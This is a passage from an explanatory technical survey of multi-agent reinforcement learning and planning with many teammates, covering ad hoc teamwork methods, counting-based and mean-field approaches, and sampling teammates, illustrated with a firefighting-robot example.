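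For the firefighting robots, a summary might be enough, because the robot only needs to know roughly how many others are heading for the huge fire, not which ones. But the loss gives no special weight to this count. It rewards accurate reconstruction of every teammate's observation and action, including details that don't affect the robot's choice, and these details compete with the count for space in the vector. The missing identities would matter more in a task with roles, such as a kitchen where one cook is slow at chopping.

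### POAM, RecBayes and later work

LIAM trains one agent, but a fire service that owns 20 of the 100 robots would want to train all 20 to work with each other and with 80 strangers. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Rahman et al., 2024) defined this problem and proposed POAM (Policy Optimization with Agent Modelling) to solve it. Each controlled robot runs an encoder on its own history to get a "team embedding", and two decoders train the encoder with essentially LIAM's loss. All the controlled robots share the weights of every network. The critic learns from the strangers' experience as well as the controlled robots', because strangers who already know the task reach good situations early in training. The policy learns only from the controlled robots' experience, since its training method works poorly on data from other policies.

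The tests covered a hunting task with three predators and four StarCraft battles with up to ten units on the learning side. The unfamiliar teammates came from five teams, each trained with a different algorithm. In every task, POAM either learned faster than the other methods or ended with a higher score. It also did better with new teams than methods without an agent model.

Later work has mostly changed how such agents train. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley Machine*, object that POAM has little theory behind it and that the value it assigns to each controlled agent may not match the agent's contribution to the team. Their method divides the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, and generally outperforms POAM on the same benchmarks. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) compares critics that cover the whole team with ones that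 cover only the controlled agents. Covering the whole team was at least as good for every combination of game and algorithm, and often significantly better, and it adds no computation when the agents act. The same paper tests MAT-NAHT, in which one transformer (a network built from attention layers) chooses actions for all the controlled agents together. This probably requires them to pool their observations while acting, which POAM does not. POAM still serves as a baseline, for instance in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

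LIAM and POAM both require the other agents' observations and actions during training. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using only the agent's own actions and observations. The agent first practises with each of K known combinations of team and task, recording this data and learning a separate policy for each combination. A recurrent classifier then learns to identify the combination from these records. When the agent joins a team, the classifier gives each combination a probability pₖ, and the agent acts on the weighted mixture of its stored policies, Σₖ pₖ πₖ. Each step requires running the classifier once and all K policies, so the computation depends on the number of known combinations, not the number of teammates.

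The experiments used foraging and hunting games with up to 970,200 states, whereas an earlier table-based method had stopped at about 4,800. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the teammate that the agent replaced scores 1, RecBayes scored at least 0.85 in all 24 comparisons and above 0.9 in 21 of them. A high score on this scale can hide a long delay, because the random policy is so slow. In the hardest hunting test, the original team needed 12 steps on average, the random policy needed 458, and one version of RecBayes needed 79, which gave it a score of 0.85. An agent of the same kind that knew the task in advance needed 18 steps, so most of the delay came from not knowing the task.

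RecBayes is only meant for teams the agent has met before, and there can be many of them. If each of the 99 teammates can be one of two types, there are 100 possible teams even when only the number of each type matters. Storing a policy for each would again require memory that grows with the size of the team.

### Many minds on a fixed budget

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Researchers have built neural networks that imitate it by predicting an agent's behaviour from its past, and most efforts to scale these up have focused on adapting quickly to one new agent after another. *Scalable Approaches for a Theory of Many Minds* (2024) considers an observer that watches many agents at once. The observer has to estimate their joint policy, meaning the probability of each joint action, with a computing budget that stays fixed as the number of agents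 grows.

One network that predicts each agent separately is easy to share, but its predictions miss any correlation between the agents. The paper proposes two changes, neither of which adds weights. The network encodes a context that covers several agents, so that the behaviour of some can inform the predictions for others. It also predicts in an abstracted space of joint actions, which is smaller than the full set.

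Like a factored belief, separate predictions fail for the 20 robots from one fire service that either all go to the large fire or all stay away. If the abstracted space had an entry for "the whole service goes", the network could give that entry a probability of one half. Choosing which joint actions to include is difficult, and the same problem arises with group models.

### What learned models cost in practice

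Papers on agent modelling often report how much experience an agent needs but not how long the computation takes. Two Master's theses from the University of Edinburgh measured computation time. Both are student projects on small tasks, so their figures are only a rough guide.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Relational Forward Models* (Höpner, 2020) times a graph network of the kind GPL uses to predict actions. The learner played two grid games with one already-trained partner. In Cooperative Navigation, the two had to stand on two tiles. In Stag Hunt, they could collect apples alone or catch a stag together for more points. The paper also times a much simpler model that counts how often the partner has taken each action after a given sequence of recent actions. *Integrating Agent Modelling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Santosh, 2024) adds a small encoder and decoder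 to MAPPO, a version of PPO with a central critic. The timed task was Simple Spread, in which agents spread out over landmarks without colliding.

| Test | No agent model | Counting model | Learned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Höpner, Cooperative Navigation, per update | 0.110 s | 0.110 s | 0.328 s |
| Höpner, Stag Hunt, per update | 0.322 s | 0.35 s | 0.627 s |
| Santosh, Simple Spread, whole run | 72.3 s | not tested | 87.8 to 92.0 s |

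In Höpner's tests, the graph network made each update take two to three times as long. In Stag Hunt, the learner with the graph network needed about three million fewer steps to reach a good score, but took up to ten hours longer. In Cooperative Navigation, no agent model helped, and neither did telling the learner exactly what its partner was about to do, because walking to the nearest free tile works well whoever the partner is. The game simulations were extremely fast, so the agent model took up much of the total time. With a slow simulator, the same model would increase the total time by a much smaller percentage, and needing three million fewer steps might save time overall.

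The evidence warrants caution because Höpner's graph network predicted actions much less accurately than the original work on such networks had reported, and the Stag Hunt result rests on two training runs per method. The counting model's results in Stag Hunt varied too much to show whether it helped.

Santosh's networks added much less overhead, between 21 and 27 per cent, but they also brought little benefit. In the easier tasks, agents with a model mostly scored no better than agents without one, and in a more complex battle between mixed units they scored slightly better. Larger summaries did not always help. Vectors of 64 numbers did worse than vectors of 32 in the battle, and the best size in Simple Spread was about 10. Santosh warns that the overhead depends heavily on the number of agents, because the network has to predict all of them. Neither thesis measured how the overhead grows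 as agents are added.

The deadline calculation in the firefighting example assumed that drawing a teammate's action takes 10 microseconds, but in Höpner's timings the graph network took about 11 milliseconds per prediction. At that speed, a robot that made its predictions one at a time could make about 450 in 5 seconds, fewer than half of the 990 needed to simulate a single ten-step future with 99 teammates. Processing many predictions at once would help a great deal, but a planner that simulates hundreds of futures needs either a much smaller network or a summary that it computes only once.

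### When agents model their partners unprompted

Agent models take the least extra work when they form without anyone building them, as Mon-Williams and colleagues found in the memory of Overcooked agents that could decide their partner's job. To test whether these models keep up with changes, the researchers switched partners halfway through a 600-step game, replacing one that was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production recovered in all three kitchens they tested, and the agent moved its new partner to the other job. About half of its training games had included such a switch. In another experiment, the agent could sense only its own position and direction and what it was holding, so it had to judge a partner by the results. It still delivered an average of 9.4 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with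 only one partner and 1.1 for a network without memory.

Variety in training and a working memory therefore seem to matter more than seeing the partner directly. However, the learner's memory held 128 numbers, which would be about 1.3 for each of 99 teammates. A recurrent policy would have to learn from the reward alone which facts about the team to keep.

Evidence is mixed on whether an explicit agent model does better than a recurrent policy without one. LIAM generally beat such a policy, but in *JaxAHT* the explicit models clearly helped only in Overcooked. A plain recurrent policy is a sensible baseline because it adds no computation, and an agent model should have to beat it within the same computing time.

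### When teammates differ

Sharing works best if the teammates are alike. Suppose the robot trains one network on teams in which half of the robots go to the nearest fire first and half go to the largest, without telling the network which type each robot is. For a teammate with fire A nearest and fire C largest, the network predicts C with probability 0.4, the average of 0.1 and 0.7. This is wrong for every individual, but if all 99 teammates are in that position, the expected number at C is 39.6, which is about right for an evenly mixed team. Now suppose that today's team has 79 "nearest first" robots and only 20 "largest first". The expected number at C is then 79 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.7 = 21.9. The network still predicts about 40, so the robot concludes that C has more than the 30 robots it needs and goes elsewhere, leaving C with too few.

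One solution is to give the shared network an input that distinguishes the teammates. GPL does this with its type vectors, so the same weights can produce very different predictions for two teammates. The robot needs to have seen enough of each teammate to estimate its type vector, which is difficult in smoke. The network must also be large enough to represent every kind of behaviour, and training it on one kind can make it worse at another.

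Copying one policy to several agents can also hurt a team whose members need to act differently. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, by Wang and colleagues, gives an example in which three agents each pick 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them picks 1. A designer controls two of the agents, and the third is a stranger that picks 1 a third of the time. If the designer gives both agents the same random rule, the team wins at most 4/9 of the time. If one always picks 0 and the other always picks 1, it wins 2/3 of the time. The two agents can still share weights, as long as an input such as an identity number lets them behave differently.

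The other solution is to share one network within each cluster of teammates. If the robots come from five fire services and each service programs its robots alike, the robot can keep one network per service. It stores five networks instead of 99, and each learns from about 20 robots. The prediction for today's team is then correct as long as the robot knows which service each teammate belongs to. With more clusters, the robots within each are more alike but each network has less data, and with 99 clusters the robot is back to modelling every teammate separately.

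Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Factorized Q-Learning for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems*, share networks within groups in this way, although their networks estimate the value of actions instead of predicting them. All agents in a group use the same estimate:

Qᵢ = Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) + λ V(sᵢ, aᵢ) · Ū

The first term depends only on agent i's own state and action. A shared network computes the vector U from another agent's state and latest action, and Ū is the average of U over all the other agents. The product of Ū and V, a vector for agent i, represents the interactions between pairs of agents, and λ sets their weight. A system with G groups needs only G such functions.

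Zhou and colleagues say the computation is G times that of one agent's function, however many agents there are. This is true of the number of weights, but computing Ū still requires the state and latest action of every other agent. They acknowledge that training takes more computation as the group grows, and they also tested a version that includes only agents within a radius of 13 grid squares, which still did well against the other methods.

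The first experiment was a traffic game, in which 100 or 500 agents each choose a number from 0 to 9 and the total should come close to a target. Factorised Q-learning was the only method among the best at both sizes. Agents that learned independently did well with 100, but only because 100 random choices add up to about 450, which is close to one of the targets, 400. With 500 agents they failed. The second experiment was a battle between two armies of 64 soldiers, where factorised Q-learning clearly beat its rivals over 100 battles against each. In both games the groups were known in advance and their members were identical, so the results are good evidence that sharing works at this scale under those conditions.

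Very small models reduce the need for sharing. Dodampegama and Sridharan (2025), in *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork*, predict each teammate, or each type of teammate, with a set of short decision trees. Each tree gives a yes or no for one action and can stop after a single question. An initial model needs only 1,000 examples of behaviour, and the agent revises it when its predictions keep failing. The experiments had at most three such agents and one human, doing household tasks in a simulator. With 99 teammates, separate models would need 99,000 examples, while models of five types would need 5,000, so grouping still helps even when each model needs little data.

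Neither clusters nor small trees change the number of predictions. A robot with five shared networks still makes 99 predictions per step, one for each teammate, unless it makes one prediction for a whole cluster, as a group model does.

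## Counting actions instead of tracking individuals

A huge fire goes out if any 30 robots fight it. Researchers call a problem anonymous when outcomes depend on how many agents of each type take each action, not on which agents take them. In such a problem, swapping the actions of two teammates of the same type never changes the probabilities of the next state, the planner's observations or its reward. The planner can therefore work out only how many robots will go to each fire, instead of considering all 4⁹⁹ joint actions.

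A configuration is the number of agents taking each action. For example, 25 robots go to fire A, 20 go to B, 30 go to C and 24 recharge. About 10⁵⁶ joint actions produce this configuration, and a planner that counts robots treats them all as the same event.

With n agents and m actions, there are C(n + m − 1, m − 1) configurations, where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. For 99 robots of one type and four actions, that is C(102, 3) = 102 × 101 × 100 / 6 = 171,700. If there are several types, the planner counts each type separately, and the total number of configurations is the product of the numbers for each type.

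| Types among the 99 teammates | Configurations |
|---|---|
| One type | 171,700 |
| Two types, of 50 and 49 | 5.2 × 10⁸ |
| Five types, of 19 or 20 each | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Every robot its own type | 4 × 10⁵⁹ |

Each added type reduces the saving, but types need separate counts only if they affect the outcome differently. "Nearest first" and "largest first" robots choose different fires but spray the same amount of water. The planner needs their types to predict where each will go, but can then count them all together. If half the robots had tanks twice as large, it would have to count the two halves separately.

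### The many-agent interactive POMDP

Sonu and colleagues used configurations to plan exactly among hundreds of agents, in a model they call the many-agent interactive POMDP. An early version appeared in *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015). The method starts from a factored belief, which the planner uses to get a probability for each teammate's action. Eck and colleagues point out that an agent cannot see the others' choices, so the planner needs a probability for every possible configuration.

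It calculates these probabilities by adding one teammate at a time. Suppose a robot considers two teammates and wants to know how many will go to fire C. It gives the first a probability of 0.4 and the second, which it has seen heading there once, a probability of 0.625. After the first teammate, the count is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. The second teammate either adds one to the count or leaves it alone:

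- The count is 0 with probability 0.6 × 0.375 = 0.225.
- The count is 1 with probability 0.6 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.525.
- The count is 2 with probability 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.25.

For a single action, each new teammate adds one more possible count, so 99 teammates take about 9,900 multiplications. Tracking the counts of all four actions together takes about 17 million. The result is exact if the teammates choose independently.

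The example used only the count at fire C because robots at A or B make no difference to C. Sonu and colleagues call this context-specific independence: in a given situation, only some of the counts matter. In their protest problem, two police troops together can calm any site, so when both go to the same site, the planner can ignore how many protesters are there. If only one troop goes, the planner must count the protesters who gather at that site but can ignore those who move between the other two. The planner puts all irrelevant actions into a single dummy category. For fire C, this leaves 100 possible counts, from 0 to 99, instead of 171,700 configurations. With 50 large-tank robots and 49 small-tank ones, it leaves 51 × 50 = 2,550 instead of 520 million.

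The saving shows up directly in the size of the planner's tables. Without these shortcuts, the table of probabilities for how one part of the state changes has on the order of

|X|² × |A₀| × |A|ᴺ

entries, where X is the set of values that this part can take (such as the intensity of the protest at one site), A₀ is the set of the planner's own actions, and A is the set of actions of each of the N other agents. With counts, the size is on the order of

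|X|² × |A₀| × (N/k)ᵏ

where k is the largest number of type-action pairs that matter in any one situation. The number of agents has moved from the exponent to the base, so for a fixed k the table grows polynomially. The formula gives the rate of growth, not the exact size. With 99 robots and k = 3 it gives about 36,000, while the exact number of configurations is 171,700. Adding types or relevant actions raises k, so the method works best when there are far fewer types than agents.

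Counting avoids enumerating exponentially many joint actions, but it does not reduce the number of agent models. The robot still stores and updates a belief about each of its 99 teammates. Updating its belief about one teammate also requires a distribution over what the others did, so in the general case the planner repeats the counting 99 times, leaving out a different teammate each time.

### Exact plans among 2,000 agents

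Sonu and colleagues tested how much each shortcut contributes. The table shows the time taken to plan three steps ahead with five other agents on the protest and traffic problems.

| Problem | No shortcuts | Anonymity only | Anonymity, ignoring irrelevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 2,480 s | 24 s | 18 s |
| Traffic | 26,970 s | 23 s | 13 s |

Anonymity accounted for nearly all of the saving, and the shortcuts did not lower the plan's expected value. Ignoring irrelevant actions helped more in the traffic problem, because two of each vehicle's four possible moves take it away from the busy junction.

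Neither shortcut reduces the number of possible futures, which in the protest problem multiplies by 72 with every extra step. To search fewer of them, Sonu and colleagues used branch and bound, which skips options that cannot be the best. For each action, the planner calculates quick lower and upper bounds on its value. The lower bound assumes that the planner ignores its later observations and that the other agents act in the most harmful configuration. The upper bound assumes the most helpful configuration and more knowledge of the state than the planner will have. The planner skips any action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound, so the final plan is still exact. The bounds depend only on physical states, so they take no longer to compute with 2,000 agents than with 20.

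They added a third problem, based on the mobile game *Clash of Clans*, in which the planner defends a settlement by building walls and cannons on its four sides. The attackers are either weak soldiers who recover quickly or strong ones who recover slowly, and each can attack from any side or retreat to recover.

| Problem | Other agents | Steps ahead | Full search | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
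| Protest | 1,000 | 3 | 6,782 s | 465 s |
| Protest | 2,000 | 4 | out of memory | 21,534 s |
| Traffic | 1,000 | 3 | 104,393 s | 12,439 s |
| *Clash of Clans* | 1,000 | 3 | 1,897 s | 1,190 s |
| *Clash of Clans* | 2,000 | 3 | out of memory | 11,089 s |

The longest protest run took just under six hours, a very large improvement over earlier exact planners, which had struggled with five other agents. The plans also made sense. With up to 50 protesters, the police sent one troop to each of two sites with intense protests. With more protesters, one troop could not control a site, so the police sent both troops to the same site.

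Planning time grows polynomially but still steeply. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 protesters made three-step planning nine times slower, and at that rate 4,000 protesters would take about ten hours. These times are for computing a complete plan in advance. A firefighting robot with 5 seconds per decision could not use this planner without changes.

The test problems also suited the method. Each had two types of agent, and the planner started with a known belief. It represented the others' behaviour as small finite-state machines that it had computed beforehand.

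Sonu and colleagues considered dropping the individual models and tracking only the configuration, as part of the state. This would reduce computation further, but they knew of no way to predict the next configuration without models of the agents that produce it.

### Mean-field Q-learning

Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem, because an agent can learn from experience how valuable an action is given the others' average behaviour. The survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) with being the first to apply mean-field theory to multi-agent reinforcement learning. Physicists use the theory to study many interacting particles, replacing neighbours' individual effects on a particle with their average effect.

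Yang and colleagues write each action as a list of zeros with a single 1. With four actions, going to fire C is (0, 0, 1, 0). The average of all the neighbours' lists, ā, gives the fraction of them taking each action, for example (0.25, 0.20, 0.30, 0.25). This average is the configuration divided by the number of neighbours, and it has four entries whether there are 99 neighbours or 9,999.

The method first assumes that the value Q of a joint action, for agent j in state s, is an average over pairs of agents. It then replaces each neighbour's action with ā:

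Qʲ(s, a) = (1/Nʲ) Σₖ Qʲ(s, aʲ, aᵏ) ≈ Qʲ(s, aʲ, āʲ)

where Nʲ is the number of neighbours. The second step uses a Taylor expansion around the average. Each neighbour's action equals ā plus a deviation. The deviations sum to zero, so the first-order terms cancel and only second-order terms remain. Yang and colleagues show that each of these lies between −2M and 2M, where M limits how fast the slope of Q can change. This bound does not shrink as neighbours are added. The approximation is good only if the leftover terms cancel one another, which Yang and colleagues expect when the neighbours are alike and close by.

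After each step, the agent moves its estimate towards the reward r plus the discounted value v of the next state:

Qʲ(s, aʲ, āʲ) ← (1 − α) Qʲ(s, aʲ, āʲ) + α [r + γ v(s′)]

where α is the learning rate and γ is the discount. The agent then favours actions with high estimated values. It cannot know the neighbours' current average before it acts, so it uses the average from the previous step, as the policy equation in *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes explicit. Its new policy changes the average that its neighbours respond to, and the process repeats until policies and averages settle. Yang and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone. The proof makes a strong assumption about every situation that arises in training, though they found that learning worked in practice without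 it.

Their first test was the number-picking traffic game that Zhou and colleagues later used, with a target of 400. Every method did well with 100 agents, but with 500 and 1,000, only the two mean-field methods learned a good solution and the other four failed. In a battle between armies of 64, mean-field Q-learning clearly beat ordinary Q-learning, but a mean-field version of a different algorithm, actor-critic, lost badly to it. The choice of learning algorithm therefore mattered at least as much as the mean field.

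### What an average hides

An average doesn't show how far the actual number may be from it. Suppose each of 99 robots goes to the huge fire with probability 0.3. The expected number is 29.7, just short of the 30 needed. A planner that uses only this average would calculate that its own robot will make the difference, and would value the trip at the full 60 points. But the number of robots has a standard deviation of about 4.6, and the trip is worth only about 5 points, as in the earlier calculation. Using the full distribution of the count gives the correct value. Mean-field Q-learning partly avoids the error because it learns from actual rewards, so its estimates include the variation that occurred in training.

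Variation matters less as the team grows, as long as a small change in the average has only a small effect. This condition fails near a threshold, where one extra robot changes the reward by 60 points however large the team is.

Differences between agents cause another error. Suppose 30 robots go to fire C, and large-tank robots carry twice as much water. The 30 could bring anything from 30 to 60 small tanks' worth with the same average action. A network trained on mixed teams will again learn something in between. Keeping a separate average for each type corrects this. With four actions, each added type adds only four numbers to the network's input, even though the number of configurations multiplies. The network still needs enough training data to learn what the combinations mean.

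*Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (Makkar, Unger and colleagues, 2026) studied what the average should contain. In its test game, each agent travels from one of five origins to one of five destinations through two intermediate stops, and roads slow down as more agents use them. There are 25 origin-destination pairs with 16 routes each, so a full description of the population takes 400 numbers, but travel times depend only on the loads on the 56 roads.

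The simplest approach averages the agents' origins, destinations and stops separately, which takes 26 numbers. These averages determine the load on the 16 middle roads but not on the other 40, because they do not show how many agents from a given origin chose a given first stop. Similarly, if half of a robot team is near fire C and half has full tanks, a planner cannot work out from those two averages whether the robots near C are the ones with water.

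Makkar and colleagues instead pass each sampled agent's description through a small network and average the results, so training can find the combinations that matter. With the same number of weights and the same training budget, this predicted rewards better than averaging the raw descriptions. With plenty of data, it was nearly as accurate as a model given the true road loads. The experiment uses a single-step game and tests only this part of their full algorithm, which has theoretical guarantees but needs too much computation to run.

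They also proved that the current average may not be enough to value an action over several steps, even if it contains everything that affects the present step. Suppose 30 robots are at the huge fire. In one team they stay until it is out, and in another they all leave to recharge after one step. The current average is the same in both teams, but joining the robots at the fire is worth much more in the first. A robot therefore needs to know the current average and predict how it will change.

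### Mean-field methods with opponents

Opponents make this prediction harder, because a whole team may change its behaviour in response. *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras, 2025) presents MF-MAPPO, a method for two large teams with opposite goals. All members of a team share one policy, which takes as input the agent's own state and the fraction of each team in each state. The critic takes only these fractions as input. The networks grow with the number of states but not with the number of agents.

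Jeloka and colleagues prove that a large team loses little by sharing one policy, although sharing was a serious handicap for the three agents that each had to pick 0 or 1. Against the worst possible opponents, whose members may all behave differently, the best shared policy falls short of the best set of individual policies by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the size of the smaller team. The proof requires the agents within each team to be identical. It also requires rewards and dynamics to change smoothly with the fractions, so it does not apply well to fires with thresholds.

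In a version of rock-paper-scissors played by whole populations, MF-MAPPO reached an average reward of −0.331, where the exact solution is −1/3. Training took 2 hours 17 minutes. DDPG-MFTG, an earlier method for the same kind of team game, took almost 61 hours and never found the solution. Simpler adaptations of existing methods came nearly as close as MF-MAPPO in about three hours, so the gain over them was modest. It was larger in a battle of 100 against 100 on a grid, where one team tries to reach target squares and the other blocks it. Against each of five defending teams, the attackers trained with MF-MAPPO scored between 76 and 86, and the next best attackers scored between 62 and 77. On a larger grid, attackers with the same policy split into groups and feinted towards one target before switching to another, which was possible because agents in different positions respond differently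 to the same fractions.

An agent rarely sees the whole opposing team. Jeloka and colleagues let each agent estimate the opponents' distribution during play, which gives it a single online model of the opposing team. An agent starts with the opponents it can see. Over several rounds, it exchanges estimates with nearby teammates, averages them, and adjusts the result to match its own observations. The policy is trained with full information and a penalty that keeps small errors in the estimate from changing its actions much. The resulting loss of reward is at most proportional to the estimation error, plus a term that shrinks as 1/√N.

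The benefit of more communication is less clear. The average loss was 4.56 with three rounds, 4.97 with five and 4.53 with twelve, and the confidence intervals overlap. More rounds mainly made the results more consistent. The firefighting robots have no radio, so they could not use this estimator and would have to infer the distribution from what they can see of the fires.

*Variational Stochastic Games* (2025) starts by modelling opponents individually. For each recorded game, its basic algorithm loops over all N agents and updates an estimate of what each one wants and how it behaves. For large populations of interchangeable agents, the method replaces the others' states and actions with a mean field, a single distribution over the whole population. A learner that starts with per-teammate modelling can therefore switch to a mean field when the agents are alike, but their similarity is both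 the reason for switching and the condition for doing so safely.

### Coordinating through one shared price

In some problems, agents can coordinate without predicting one another. In Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, the agents control buildings with batteries and solar panels. Each tries to minimize its electricity costs, and together they must keep their average grid use below a limit c. The only information an agent needs about the others is how scarce electricity is, which one number can express.

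This number is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works like a price on the shared resource. Each building's policy takes λ as an input and learns in advance how to act at any price. While the system runs, each building keeps its own copy, λᵢ, and updates it in two steps:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ − α(c/N − uᵢ))

λᵢ ← λᵢ − ε(λᵢ − average of the neighbours' λ)

where uᵢ is the building's latest electricity use, c/N is an equal share of the limit, and α and ε are step sizes. The price rises when a building uses more than its share. The second step pulls the copies together, so the shared price comes to reflect total use although no building ever sees the total.

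In a test with seven buildings, this method cost 0.086 per cent more than a central controller that always knew the total, and both kept within the limit in all ten runs. Without the averaging step, the buildings kept within the limit only by putting off some of their electricity demand indefinitely. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also ran the system with 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 agents. Running time grew linearly with the number of agents, and the copies of λ converged at every size. Training time did not grow, because the buildings needed only two policies, one for normal demand and one for double demand, which took 27 minutes to train in total. Only the seven-building test included a comparison with a central controller, so the extra cost of decentralisation at 1,000 agents is unknown.

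The method depends on separable dynamics, meaning that one agent's actions never affect another agent's state:

P(s′ | s, a) = Πᵢ Pᵢ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

The rewards must also be sums of individual rewards, and each agent must choose its action from its own local information. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues say that this rules out cooperative navigation in a shared space and robots handling objects together. It also rules out the firefighting problem, because the effect of 30 robots at a huge fire is not the sum of their separate contributions. A price could still help with part of that problem. If the robots shared a water depot that could refill only ten at a time, a rising price could lead those with half-full tanks to wait.

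### Correlated teammates and individuals who matter

Counts can describe the result of a joint plan, but the usual ways of predicting counts miss the coordination behind it. Suppose the 20 robots from one fire service either all go to the huge fire or all stay away, with equal probability, and each of the other 79 goes with probability 0.2. On average, 25.8 robots go. If the planner treats all 99 as independent, it puts the chance of at least 30 arriving at about 19 per cent. The true chance is about 48 per cent, because the fire almost always goes out if the service comes and almost never does otherwise. The planner also puts the chance that its own robot makes the difference at about 7 per cent, when it is actually below 1 per cent. A mean field has the same problem, because the average is 25.8 whether the 20 robots act together or independently.

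The counting procedure can handle this if the planner adds the whole service in one step, raising the count by 20 with probability one half and leaving it unchanged otherwise. The planner then needs a model of how the service acts as a unit, which it cannot derive from the models of the 20 members.

Counting also discards information about individuals who matter. Suppose only one robot carries the foam needed to put out a fuel fire. The planner can treat that robot as a type with one member, which gives 4 × 166,650 = 666,600 configurations instead of 171,700. That is manageable, but each further special robot multiplies the total by almost four, and with ten of them there are about 10¹¹. A robot can also matter because others follow it. If 20 robots copy a leader, the planner can predict all 20 from where the leader goes, but a configuration doesn't show which of the 99 robots is the leader.

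## Modelling only some of the teammates

Counting actions shortens the planner's calculations, but a robot still has to predict what each of its 99 teammates will do. To reduce this work, it can model a sample of 20 teammates, much as a pollster questions a sample of voters, and assume that the rest behave in the same proportions. It can also leave out teammates that are too far away to affect it in time.

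### Polling the team

Eck and colleagues built a planner, I-POMCPO, that models a sample of a robot's neighbours to estimate how all of them will behave. When a robot joins the task, it picks a sample of neighbours from each type and keeps a model of each robot in the sample. The planner then runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates one future after another, builds a tree of the robot's possible actions and observations, and spends more simulations on the actions that have done well so far.

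At each step of a simulated future, the planner needs a configuration (the number of robots taking each action). It draws an action from each modelled teammate's policy and calculates the share taking each action. It then draws an action for every neighbour of the same type, modelled or not, using those shares as probabilities. If 6 of 20 modelled robots go to fire C, each of the 99 neighbours goes there with probability 0.3. The counts then follow a multinomial distribution, which extends repeated coin tossing to more than two outcomes. Drawing from a list of four shares takes much less computation than running a policy, so planning time depends mainly on how many teammates the robot models.

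This procedure adds noise when the policies involve chance. If every robot's true probability of going to the huge fire is 0.3, the sample's share varies from one simulated step to the next, and the simulated number of robots at the fire has a standard deviation of about 11 instead of the true 4.6. The simulated chance that exactly 29 others arrive is below 4 per cent, compared with a true chance of about 9 per cent, so the trip looks less than half as valuable as it is. Averaging the 20 policies' probabilities, instead of drawing one action from each, would remove this noise.

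The robot chooses its sample only once, so the choice adds nothing to planning time. It picks enough neighbours for each action that a type can take, starting with the action open to the most neighbours. A teammate that can reach several fires is therefore more likely to be chosen. Eck and colleagues consider this useful, because such teammates tend to be influential and hard to predict. But the error bounds assume random sampling, and this sample is not fully random. Because the sample never changes, an unlucky one also misleads the robot for the whole mission.

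### Teammates that come and go

I-POMCPO was designed for open systems, in which agents may leave and return. A firefighting robot with an empty tank, for example, leaves to recharge for two steps on average and cannot help until it returns. A planner therefore has to predict whether a teammate is present as well as what it will do.

Adding a "present or absent" variable to the state for every neighbour doubles the number of states each time, so 40 neighbours multiply it by about a trillion. Eck and colleagues instead put the variable inside each teammate's model, so each additional modelled teammate adds only one variable. As the planner simulates the future, it updates these variables when tanks run dry and refill, and it uses the modelled teammates to estimate what share of the whole team is away. It assumes that agents only leave and return, and no new ones arrive.

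### How many teammates to model

The number of teammates to model follows from the standard margin of error in a poll, corrected for the fact that the team is finite. To estimate the share of N teammates of one type taking an action to within e, the robot needs a sample of

n ≥ N x² / (N − 1 + x²), where x = t / 2e

and t is a value from Student's t-distribution, about 2 for 95 per cent confidence. The formula assumes the worst case, in which half the teammates take the action. For 50 teammates, Eck and colleagues calculate that the robot must model 34 to keep the error within 0.1, or 18 to keep it within 0.2. The same formula gives these sample sizes for larger teams:

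| Teammates of one type | To model, for an error within 0.1 | To model, for an error within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34 | 45 |
| 99 | 51 | 80 |
| 999 | 90 | 280 |

The saving is modest for a team of 99 and large for a team of 999, because the precision of the estimate depends mostly on the sample size. If the team is evenly split over whether to take an action, modelling 20 of 99 robots estimates the share taking it with a standard error of √(0.25/20) × √(79/98), or about 0.10. Modelling 20 of 999 gives a standard error of about 0.11.

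Whether an error of 0.1 is acceptable depends on the task. At the huge fire, an error that large can change the estimated value of the robot's trip about tenfold.

Sampling is less efficient when teammates come in different types, because the robot has to sample each type separately. If the 99 teammates come in five types of 19 or 20 each, the robot has to model 89 of them to keep every share within 0.1. The formula also covers only the error from extrapolating. Modelling more teammates reduces that error but doesn't correct errors in the models.

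Eck and colleagues also bound the regret, which is the reward a robot loses by planning with estimated probabilities instead of the true ones. Over k steps, the regret is at most

2 ε × |C| × Rmax × [γᵏ⁻¹ + (1 + 3γ|Ω| / (1 − γ)) / (1 − γ)]

where ε is the largest error in the probability of any configuration, |C| is the number of configurations, Rmax is the largest reward, γ is the discount and |Ω| is the number of possible observations. The loss therefore grows at most in proportion to ε. But the bound is far too loose to choose a sample size with. For 99 robots of one type, split evenly over four actions, an error of 0.1 in the shares gives a limit on ε of about 3 × 10¹¹, although no probability can be wrong by more than 1. Experiments have to show whether sampling works.

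### Why modelling fewer teammates earned more

The experiments covered five versions of the wildfire task with 40 to 50 agents, each a ground firefighter or a helicopter, which puts out fires twice as fast. The number of joint actions ranged from about 3 × 10²¹ to 1.3 × 10³⁰, and the number of configurations from 15,256 to 9.7 million. An older interactive POMDP planner had run for almost a week on the simplest version, reduced to ten agents, without producing a usable policy.

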